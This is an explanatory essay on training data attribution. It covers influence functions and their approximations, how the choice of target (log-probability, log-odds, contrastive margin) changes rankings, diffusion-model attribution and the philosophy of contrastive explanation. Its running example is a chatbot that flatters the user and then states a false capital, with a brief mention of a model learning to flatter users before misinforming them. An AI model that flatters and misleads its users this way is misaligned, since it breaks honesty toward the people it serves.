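# Choosing what behavior to explain when tracing model outputs back to training data

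## How training data attribution works

Training data attribution scores the examples in a model's training set by how much each one contributed to something the model did. Researchers use the scores to find mislabeled data, to choose data for further training, and to judge whether a model is repeating one text or generalizing from many. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides any such analysis into a behavior to explain, the training items that can receive credit for it, and a measure that connects the two. Most of the technical work concerns the measure. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that for the behavior, most studies default to how well the model predicts the text in question.

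That default can miss what someone wants to know. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it replies, "Great question! The capital of Australia is Sydney." The capital is Canberra, and an engineer asks which training texts are responsible for the reply. If the engineer means the whole reply, texts with cheerful openings are as relevant as texts about Australia. But the engineer may care only about the word "Sydney", or may want to know why the model wrote "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", in which case a text that makes both cities more likely explains little. The engineer might also want to know where the model learned the general habit of flattering users before giving them false information. Each of these questions needs its own calculation.

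### Probabilities, losses and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the reply's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the reply.

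These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a language model, the loss on a text is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to it, so a less probable text has a higher loss. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Each training step computes the gradient on a few texts and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

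Other quantities that vary smoothly with the parameters also have gradients, including the log-probability of the whole Australian reply and the log-probability of "Sydney" alone. The target is the number the analyst picks to represent the behavior. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used the log-probability of a completion given its prompt, but the mathematics that follows does not require that choice.

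### The influence function

The most literal way to credit a training text is to delete it, retrain the model and measure how the target changes, which is called the leave-one-out effect. This takes one training run per text, which is impractical for a training set like the 365 million passages used in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). Influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning.

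The trick is to replace deletion with a very small change of weight. Write θ for the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, and f(θ) for the target. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

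At a minimum the gradient of this expression is zero, and it must stay zero as ε grows. The extra weight pulls the parameters toward a better fit of z. As they leave the old minimum, the loss on the rest of the data starts to rise and pulls them back. The strength of that second pull depends on how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, which the Hessian H, the table of its second derivatives, records. Setting the two pulls in balance gives

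$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

This is how the fitted parameters move. The chain rule converts their movement into movement of the target, and the result is the influence score of z:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted effect of deletion is the score times −1/N. This approximation can be close, as a one-parameter model shows. Suppose the parameter is the average height of 1,000 people, which is the number that minimizes squared error, and the target is that average itself. The formula predicts that deleting a person 20 cm taller than average lowers the average by 20/1000 cm, while the true decrease is 20/999 cm.

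The training gradient ∇L(z) is the push that z exerts on the parameters, and it tends to be large for examples that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points: the same push moves the parameters further in directions where the loss on those points changes little. They tested a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a given test 7, but many of those images turned out to hurt once it was included.

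The target gradient ∇f measures how changes to the parameters affect the behavior under study. Only this factor depends on the target, so an analyst who switches from the whole reply to the word "Sydney" changes ∇f but not the training gradients or the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues use this separation to save computation. They multiply the target gradient by the inverse curvature once per query (the prompt and output under study), then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

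Here, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the target, so deleting it lowers the target. Conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang used the loss on a test example as their target, so in their paper a positive value means the example is harmful. When the target is a log-probability, its gradient is minus the gradient of the query's loss. This minus sign cancels the one in the influence formula, which is why many papers write the formula without one.

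### What the score estimates

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, so it has only one lowest point, and that training has reached that point. The score then approximates the leave-one-out effect well. Koh and Liang checked this with logistic regression on handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. In a small convolutional network that violated the assumptions, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its already trained parameters instead of from scratch.

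Larger networks do worse. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, from the training sets of several image classifiers. They compared the influence estimates of the change in test loss with three measured versions of it. The correlations on handwritten digits were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
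|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

No single entry in the two retraining columns is very reliable, because each network had only twenty deletions and a randomly chosen example has a tiny effect. Still, the contrast between these columns and the last one is hard to dismiss.

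That column refers to the proximal Bregman response function, which Bae and colleagues proposed as the thing influence functions really approximate in a neural network. Start from the finished parameters θˢ, whether or not training had converged, and solve a modified problem:

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(h_i(\theta),h_i(\theta^s)\big)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

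Here hᵢ(θ) is the network's output on training example i. The first term penalizes any change in those outputs. It measures change with the Bregman divergence D, which is how much the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. With the usual losses, this works like training the network on its own earlier predictions instead of the original labels. The middle term gives z its extra weight, and the last term keeps the parameters near where they were. For the chatbot, the question is roughly whether "Sydney" would become more likely if someone nudged the finished model to fit this one text slightly better while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

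Working through the same steps as before gives the same formula with a substitute for the Hessian:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\,\nabla f(\theta^s)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

The matrix G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the curvature computed by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. Using G in place of the Hessian also avoids a practical problem. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that if training stops short of a minimum, the Hessian can have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the derivation then fails. G never has negative curvature, and the damping term λI removes the zeros.

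Bae and colleagues divide the difference between an influence estimate and the result of true retraining into five parts. Three arise because the estimate measures something other than the effect of retraining. It starts from the finished model instead of from scratch, stays close to that model, and doesn't train it any further. The other two are errors from using a linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly. The first three parts made up most of the difference on every task they tried, including one with a small language model. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

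Nudging a finished model can plausibly reveal which training texts the model represents as similar to its output, but it is a poor way to learn how the behavior developed during training. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss events such as the formation of a new circuit partway through training. They also tested their estimates against the proximal Bregman response without testing how well that response matches the effects of actual training. The leave-one-out effect is an imperfect standard too, because it varies with the randomness of retraining and can miss texts that matter only as a group.

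### Methods in use

The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to store, let alone invert. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

The option that takes the least compute is to put nothing between the two gradients. The score is then the dot product of the target gradient and the training gradient, with the sign reversed as the formula requires. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which adds up such products over several copies of the model saved during training, weighting each by the size of the training steps at that point. A training step on z lowers the loss on the query by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two loss gradients, so TracIn estimates the effect each example had when the model trained on it. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage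 when the data contain near-copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together had a large effect.

EK-FAC keeps the curvature but simplifies it. It treats each layer separately, approximates that layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, and then corrects the estimated curvature along each of the resulting directions. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

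TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shrinks every gradient with a random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix in a way that roughly preserves dot products. It then treats the network as a simple classifier that takes the shrunken gradients as input, a kind of model for which good attribution formulas already exist. It needs only a handful of trained models, while earlier methods needed thousands.

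TrackStar, a method from Chang and colleagues, also projects gradients, but first rescales each entry by its typical size during training. Its curvature estimate mixes in gradients from the queries, which reduces the weight of features common to all of them, such as the wording of a prompt template. The team used it to search a corpus of 160 billion tokens when tracing the outputs of a model with 8 billion parameters.

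BM25 is a standard text-search score that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so researchers include it as a baseline: a gradient method that finds nothing beyond shared words isn't worth the extra computation. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 beat TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a given fact, but TrackStar was better at retrieving passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact after one further step of training.

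### Why scores are often divided by gradient length

An example that the model fits badly, such as a mislabeled image or a garbled page, has a large gradient, so its raw score is large for almost any target. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this effect in *RelatIF* with an image classifier. They collected the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. These lists had 50,000 entries but only 4,869 different images, and the model gave those images' labels an average probability of just 0.511.

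To fix this, they look for the example that changes the target most for a fixed amount of change to the whole model. They divide the score by how far the example moves the parameters, or by how much it changes the model's predictions. The score then becomes a cosine, which measures how closely two vectors' directions agree, regardless of their lengths. With this change, the lists contained about 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928. TrackStar scales its corrected gradients to length one for the same reason, as do Sindlinger and colleagues. *Influcoder* (2026) compares plain gradients by their cosine, without using the Hessian.

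The effect on results can be large. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on a fact-finding task with about 300 candidate sentences per query, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means a correct sentence always comes first. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, the score fell to 0.001. They attribute most of the drop to the missing normalization, TRAK's choice of target, and its use of that target on whole examples instead of single tokens.

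Once normalized into a cosine, a score no longer estimates how much the target would change if the example were removed. Normalization also lowers the rank of examples whose effect is large because they affect everything. Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked example and found that removing examples chosen by raw scores changed the model about ten times as much as removing those chosen by normalized scores. They acknowledge that someone debugging a model may want the examples that raw scores favor. With a single target, dividing by the length of the target gradient doesn't affect the ranking, because it rescales every score equally. But when an analyst subtracts the scores for one output from the scores for another, the two gradients can have different lengths, so the division can change which examples rank highest.

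## Turning a behavior into a number

The influence formula works for many choices of the target f(θ). Park and colleagues call this target the model output function. They say that the loss is a natural choice but that the appropriate function depends on the setting.

The target must be a single number that varies smoothly with the parameters, which rules out some obvious candidates. Suppose the target is 1 if the chatbot answers "Sydney" and 0 if it doesn't, and the chatbot always writes its most probable token. A very small change to the parameters almost never changes which token that is, so the target's gradient is zero and every training text gets a score of zero. At an exact tie between two tokens, the target jumps and has no gradient. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* when they looked for the training sentences that teach a model grammar.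 They wanted to explain how often the model prefers the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair, which is two texts that differ only in the property under study. They couldn't differentiate that accuracy, so they built a target from the log-probabilities of the two sentences.

A smooth target measures how strongly the model favors an output, which can change considerably without changing the answer. For example, if deleting a training text lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 90% to 80%, the text has a positive score even though the chatbot still answers "Sydney".

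### Scores add and subtract

The target enters the influence formula only through its gradient, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If a target combines two others with fixed weights a and b, its scores combine in the same way:

$$f=a\,f_1+b\,f_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathcal{I}_f(z)=a\,\mathcal{I}_{f_1}(z)+b\,\mathcal{I}_{f_2}(z)$$

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a training text's score for the response is the sum of its scores for the individual tokens. An analyst who cares about only one span of tokens can add up just those tokens' scores.

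The target can also be a difference between two log-probabilities. If we want to explain why the model wrote "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", the target is the log-probability of "Sydney" minus the log-probability of "Canberra". Here "Canberra" is the foil, the alternative to which we compare the actual output. Each training text's score for this target, called its contrastive score, is its score for "Sydney" minus its score for "Canberra".

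These rules hold for unnormalized scores. They also hold after dividing by the length of the training gradient, as Dai and colleagues do, because that length doesn't depend on the target. Dividing by the length of the target gradient breaks the rules unless the analyst combines the target gradients before normalizing.

### The Sydney example

A small example shows how much can depend on the target. All the numbers in it are invented. The reply is "Sure! The capital of Australia is Sydney." The model has just three parameters. Raising the first makes chatty replies more probable, raising the second makes talk of Australia and its cities more probable, and raising the third makes "Sydney" more probable as the capital and "Canberra" less so. The log-probabilities of the parts of the reply, the foil and three training texts have these gradients:

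| Text | Style | Topic | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure!" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "The capital of Australia is" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Canberra" (foil) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A: a chatty reply about cooking | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B: an article naming Canberra as the capital | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| C: a post calling Sydney the capital | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Set the Hessian to the identity matrix, so that it changes nothing. The score is then the dot product of two log-probability gradients. For example, B's score for "Sydney" is 0×0 + 4×2 + (−1)×2 = 6. The full set is:

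| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure!" | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| "The capital of Australia is" | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Whole response (sum of the three rows above) | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| "Canberra" | 0 | 10 | −4 |
| "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" | 0 | −4 | 8 |

When the target is the whole response, A, the reply about cooking, ranks first. Most of its score comes from "Sure!", and it has no effect on the false claim. Restricting the target to "Sydney" removes A but puts B first, even though B gives the correct capital. B makes the names of Australian cities more probable in general, which outweighs its small effect against "Sydney". It raises the probability of "Canberra" even more, so subtracting each text's score for "Canberra" makes B's score negative and puts C, the post with the false claim, first.

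All three rankings are correct for their targets, but they would lead to different repairs. An engineer who deleted B because it ranked first for "Sydney" would make "Sydney" more likely relative to the right answer, as B's contrastive score of −4 indicates.

Normalizing the scores, by dividing each one by the length of the training gradient, can also change the ranking. For "Sydney" alone, B then scores about 1.5 and C exactly 2, so C moves ahead without a foil. A still leads when the whole response is scored. A real model has billions of unlabeled parameters, so nobody could tell from the gradients that B ranks high because of its topic.

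### Log-probability, log-odds and margin

Researchers differ over which function of the model's probabilities to use, but some of these differences don't matter. If one target is an increasing function g of another target f, its gradient is the gradient of f multiplied by the slope g′(f). For a given query, that slope is a single positive number, so it scales every training text's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. The probability of a reply, its log-probability, and its log-probability per token therefore all give the same ranking. Using the loss instead only flips the sign of each score.

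Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), need more care. For a single token with probability p, the two derivatives are

$$\frac{d}{dp}\log p=\frac{1}{p},\qquad \frac{d}{dp}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The first is (1−p) times the second. By the chain rule the same holds for the gradients with respect to the parameters. Putting a minus sign on both quantities turns the log-probability into the training loss, also called cross-entropy, and gives

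$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{negative log-odds}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks toward zero as the model's probability for the output approaches 1. At a probability of 0.99, it is one hundredth as long as the other gradient.

When the target is one token, switching from log-probability to log-odds multiplies all scores by the same 1/(1−p), so the ranking doesn't change. For a longer target, a sum of log-odds multiplies each token's scores by that token's own factor. If we treat the three parts of the Sydney reply as single tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the factors are 2, 10 and 2.5, and the scores for the whole response become 72 for A, 135 for B and 10 for C. B now ranks above A because "The capital of Australia is" had the highest probability and so got the largest factor. Much of ordinary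 prose is predictable, so a sum of log-odds over a long reply could mostly explain its routine wording.

The margin is the difference between two log-probabilities, as in the Sydney and Canberra comparison. It can point in a new direction, and so can change the ranking even for one token. This may seem odd, because log-odds are a kind of comparison too. Write z for the raw values, or logits, that a language model computes for every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Then

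$$\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}=z_y-\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j},\qquad \log p_y-\log p_{y'}=z_y-z_{y'}$$

Log-odds compare the token y with all its competitors pooled together, while the margin compares it with one competitor, y′. The derivation above shows that the pooled comparison has the same direction as plain log-probability. So "why 'Sydney' rather than anything else?" has the same answer as "why 'Sydney'?", and the analyst has to name a foil to get a different one. (If nearly all the remaining probability is on "Canberra", the pooled comparison is already close to the margin.)

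To explain a preference across hundreds of pairs, Dai and colleagues also apply the logistic margin loss to each pair's margin m. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1+e^(−m)). Its gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −σ(−m), so each pair has a weight of σ(−m). The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. With one pair, this would again only rescale the gradient. Over many pairs, the average gradient depends mostly on those with small or negative margins, so a training sentence that supports a rule the model already follows by a wide margin can get a low score.

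| Target | Formula | One token or one pair | Several tokens or pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log p | Baseline ranking | Equal weights |
| Loss | −log p | Baseline, signs flipped | Equal weights, signs flipped |
| Log-odds | log p/(1−p) | Baseline ranking | Token weights of 1/(1−p) |
| Margin | log p(y) − log p(y′) | Ranking can change | Equal weights |
| Logistic margin loss | −log σ(m) | As the margin, signs flipped | Pair weights of σ(−m) |

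### TRAK's model output function

Log-odds came into attribution through TRAK, and for a mathematical reason. If f is the log-odds of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\log p=\log\left(1+e^{-f}\right)$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, the simple classifier that TRAK puts in place of the network. Park and colleagues obtain this classifier by approximating f as a linear function of the parameters around their trained values.

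The derivative of the training loss L with respect to the log-odds f is −(1−p), where p is the model's probability for the correct label, so the formula weights each training example by 1−p. Park and colleagues collect these weights in a matrix called Q. Multiplying an example's log-odds gradient by 1−p gives its cross-entropy gradient, up to sign. TRAK therefore uses log-odds for the target but keeps the training loss for the training examples.

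The same approach works for other models whose loss breaks down into classification problems. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, has to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, so Park and colleagues add the two log-odds. When they removed the 400 training pairs with the highest scores for a given image and caption, under 0.5% of the data, and retrained, the similarity CLIP assigned to that image and caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 pairs that CLIP rated most similar to them lowered it by 0.11. For a language model that fills in masked words, they add the log-odds of the masked tokens.

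### Log-odds on the training side

The gradient of every training text also contains the factor 1−p, which varies because each token of each document has its own probability. Replacing cross-entropy with log-odds in these gradients can therefore reorder the documents even when the target is a single token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this replacement in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. All their comparisons keep the query's target fixed as the log-odds of its answer and change only the gradients of the training documents, so the results aren't evidence about which target to choose.

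Yu and colleagues' benchmark, CATT, consists of invented facts, so a model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it. In the main task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on between 1 and 50 documents for each of 50 functions. They then asked the model for each function's output in a phrasing that none of those documents used. In a harder version, they added one distractor for each document. Each distractor was a single line that used the query's exact phrasing and ended in the same value but was about another function. A second task teaches the model rules for sorting objects into two queues. Yu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that appear among the N top-ranked ones.

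Standard methods did poorly. TRAK's recall on the main task fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK found almost nothing because of the weights in Q. The model had nearly memorized the fact documents, so their average weight was below 0.01, while the poorly learned distractors had weights of 0.17 to 0.20. Multiplying by Q ranked a distractor first for every query.

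Cross-entropy also shrinks the gradient from each token that the model already predicts confidently. A function's return value appears several times in each document about that function, and a model that has learned the value predicts it with near certainty. The return value then contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient, even though it is the token that matters for the query. In one example, using log-odds instead of cross-entropy for the document's gradient moved a document that states the fact from rank 582 of 1,000 to first.

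Yu and colleagues combined the switch to log-odds with scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of the average over all of them. In one model trained with distractors, the plain dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with top-token selection alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all versions of the benchmark, the two changes together raised recall by 35 points (TrackStar) to 72 points (the plain dot product).

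Their fuller results suggest that most of the improvement comes from log-odds. Without distractors, log-odds alone raised the average recall of the plain dot product from 0.07 to 0.99, leaving little for token selection to improve. With distractors, much of the benefit of selection seems to come from correcting a bias toward short texts. The distractors are about 12 tokens long and the fact documents about 240, so averaging over tokens dilutes the evidence in the longer documents. When Yu and colleagues kept log-odds but summed the token scores instead of averaging them, recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 without token selection. The sorting rules remained difficult for the gradient methods. The best of them, EK-FAC, rose from 0.19 to 0.55 with both changes. BM25, the text-search baseline, scored 1.00 because each rule's documents share distinctive words with the query.

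A theoretical objection to switching to the log-odds gradient is that the score no longer estimates the effect of giving a text slightly more weight. If the model already predicts a text with certainty, extra weight would barely change the finished parameters, so a small score is correct. The log-odds gradient keeps the direction of that change but does not reflect how small it is. It may still be better for finding where the model learned something, since a text can teach a fact early in training and have nothing left to add by the end.

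A retraining experiment supports this reading. Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of about 1.56 million training examples drawn from encyclopedia sentences with a word or phrase masked out. They took 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned from these examples. For each method they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, under 1% of the data, and retrained the model eight times. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by the following number of percentage points:

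| Method | As published | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Plain dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Log-odds helped every method, and token selection made little difference. Removing every example that states one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing the examples BM25 chose lowered it by 15. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern on this benchmark. Accuracy fell by 34 points when they removed the examples TRAK chose, 10 when they removed BM25's, and 12 when they removed the examples that state the facts.

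The larger drops extended beyond the 50 facts to others of the same kind, where accuracy fell by 8 to 15 points with log-odds. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed. Yu and colleagues infer that the top-ranked examples include some that teach what kind of answer a question calls for. These are like article B in the Sydney example, which ranks high because it makes any Australian city more likely. Yu and colleagues did not try a contrastive target, which might have filtered out such examples.

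Applying log-odds to long outputs would also require choosing carefully which tokens to include. Yu and colleagues dropped the formatting tokens around each answer in FTRACE-TREX because these occur in every example and the model predicts them almost perfectly. Log-odds would give such tokens very large weights. CATT has only single-token answers, so it doesn't test how well the approach works on whole replies.

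### When the wrong target predicts better

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It is trained to predict the noise added to training images, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, argue that the most natural target is the log-probability of generating a particular image. Someone with a copyright complaint, for instance, would want to know whether removing certain works from the training data makes that image much less likely. But this probability is difficult to compute and harder to differentiate, so researchers use substitutes such as the training loss on the image or the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never larger than the log-probability. Apart from a constant scale, the gradients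 of the loss and the ELBO combine the same terms, one for each noise level, with different weights.

Some substitutes with no theoretical basis work better than the loss. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how the loss on generated images would change when they retrained a small model on random subsets of its data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.15 with the gradient of the loss itself, 0.06 with the gradient of the ELBO, and 0.24 with the gradient of the squared size of the model's noise prediction, which ignores the true noise. They also removed the 1,000 top-ranked training images and retrained, and the generated pictures changed more when the ranking used the squared size.

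Zheng and colleagues had no full explanation for this result, but they suggest that the gradient of the squared size preserves more of the information in the output's gradient than the gradient of the loss does. The gradient of the loss multiplies the output's gradient by the prediction error, while the gradient of the squared size multiplies it by the prediction itself. Like 1−p in a language model, the prediction error is close to zero on examples that the model fits well.

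However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because Zheng and colleagues replaced the function in the target gradient, the training gradients and the matrix that stands in for the Hessian all at once. They also cite Park and colleagues, who found that for image classifiers, log-odds gradients predict changes in the loss better than loss gradients do. With one label per image and a single trained model, switching the target to log-odds only rescales the scores, so any gain in that setting must come from the training gradients or the matrix.

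Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed only the target gradient when predicting how the ELBO would change after retraining on random halves of the data. On a set of small photographs from two classes, the gradient of the ELBO gave a rank correlation of 0.14, and the gradient of the loss gave 0.27. On the full ten-class set, the figures were 0.10 and 0.15. So a quantity's own gradient may not be the best available predictor of changes in that quantity. They traced part of the effect to noise levels. The loss at high noise often predicts changes in the loss at low noise well, sometimes better than the low-noise loss predicts its own changes.

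An analyst may therefore have good reason to differentiate one number while trying to explain another. Analysts can judge the substitute by how well its scores predict changes in the intended quantity. For diffusion models, even the better substitutes have clear limits. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that influence functions too often predict that removing data will lower the loss on a generated image, when removal mostly raises it. They also found that with enough training data, the log-probability of a generated image hardly changes whichever half of the data they remove, so there is little change for any score to predict.

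Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, object to using the loss as a target because it can change without a change in what the model generates. They instead estimate how much removing a training image would shift the model's denoising output around the generated image, and square the size of that shift. Their method matched or beat earlier ones in retraining tests on three image collections. But squaring removes the sign, so the scores don't show whether a training image makes the result more or less likely, and they can no longer be added or subtracted across targets. Squaring the contrastive scores in the Sydney example would give 0, 16 and 64, and article B, which names the correct capital, would appear to be a minor cause of the error.

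## Asking why this output rather than another

Subtracting a foil's score from the actual output's score has a counterpart in philosophy. Since the 1970s, several philosophers have argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. If they are right, the engineer's question about which training texts are responsible for "Sydney" is incomplete until the engineer names an alternative output.

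Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) illustrates the point with an anecdote about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that's where the money is." (The story is apocryphal, according to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*.) The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery stores.

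Fred Dretske found a similar effect of emphasis in *Contrastive Statements* (1972). Suppose Clyde marries Bertha because he must be married to inherit money. The inheritance explains why Clyde *married* Bertha, but not why he married *Bertha*, since marrying another woman would also have met the condition.

### The parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), turned such observations into a theory of questions. One example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative is handing the apple back to Eve, but a poor one if the alternatives are the other fruits in the garden. The question therefore has a topic (the fact to explain) and a contrast class (a set of alternatives that includes the topic). It presupposes that the topic is the only member of the set that came true.

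The question also has what van Fraassen calls a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed. This answer is impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but useful if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

An attribution study involves similar choices. The topic is the output, and the target sets the contrast class. The relevance relation is narrow, because only training examples can count as reasons. If the chatbot wrote "Sydney" because the user's message called Sydney the capital, an attribution method will still rank the training texts, even though the most useful answer is the user's message.

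Van Fraassen denies that a complete explanation exists independently of these choices. An omniscient being would have the information to answer any why-question, but that information would not itself be an explanation. In tracing outputs to training data, the nearest equivalent would be a table of every training text's influence on every possible output, and anyone using it would still have to decide which entries to compare.

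### The argument for naming the alternatives

The case for contrast can be set out in four steps:

1. A why-question has a definite answer only once its alternatives are fixed.
2. Different alternatives can call for different causes.
3. The event itself doesn't fix the alternatives. The questioner's interests do.
4. So a request for "the cause" of an output is incomplete until someone supplies the alternatives.

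An example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré supports steps 2 and 3. A farmer blames a famine in India on drought, while an official of an international agency blames the government for not storing enough food. The drought explains why India had a famine that year rather than in other years. The lack of reserves explains why India had a famine when other countries where the rains also failed did not. Both people are explaining the same famine, so the famine itself doesn't determine which comparison to make.

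Step 1 is the disputed one. Van Fraassen defends it with the case of a mayor who has paresis, a brain disease that develops in a minority of people with untreated syphilis. His mother asks why he, of all her sons, has it, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Someone who has just learned that every member of the mayor's country club has had untreated syphilis might also ask why he has paresis. That question compares him with the other members, and it has no answer, even though his medical history is the same.

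A report of the results should name the foil, because an explanation of why the model output "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" may not explain why it output "Sydney" rather than "Melbourne". This is true even if a bare "why?" has a complete answer, so an engineer can follow the advice without accepting step 1.

### Lipton's Difference Condition

David Lewis proposed that to explain why one outcome occurred rather than another (the foil), we must cite a cause of the actual outcome that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. For example, Lewis visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this, because it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

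Peter Lipton found that this test can accept causes that don't explain the contrast. Suppose both universities had invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still pass the test, because it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton's alternative, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), is the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. If only Monash invited Lewis, its invitation meets the condition. If Oxford also invited him, the corresponding event is present and the explanation fails. Similarly, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis only if Jones didn't have syphilis.

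The condition resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that share every possible cause except one. But a "corresponding" event is hard to define. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, points out that Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis is also an absence, and obviously the wrong one. Real pairs of cases also nearly always differ in several causes, some of which work against each other, and the condition provides no way to weigh them.

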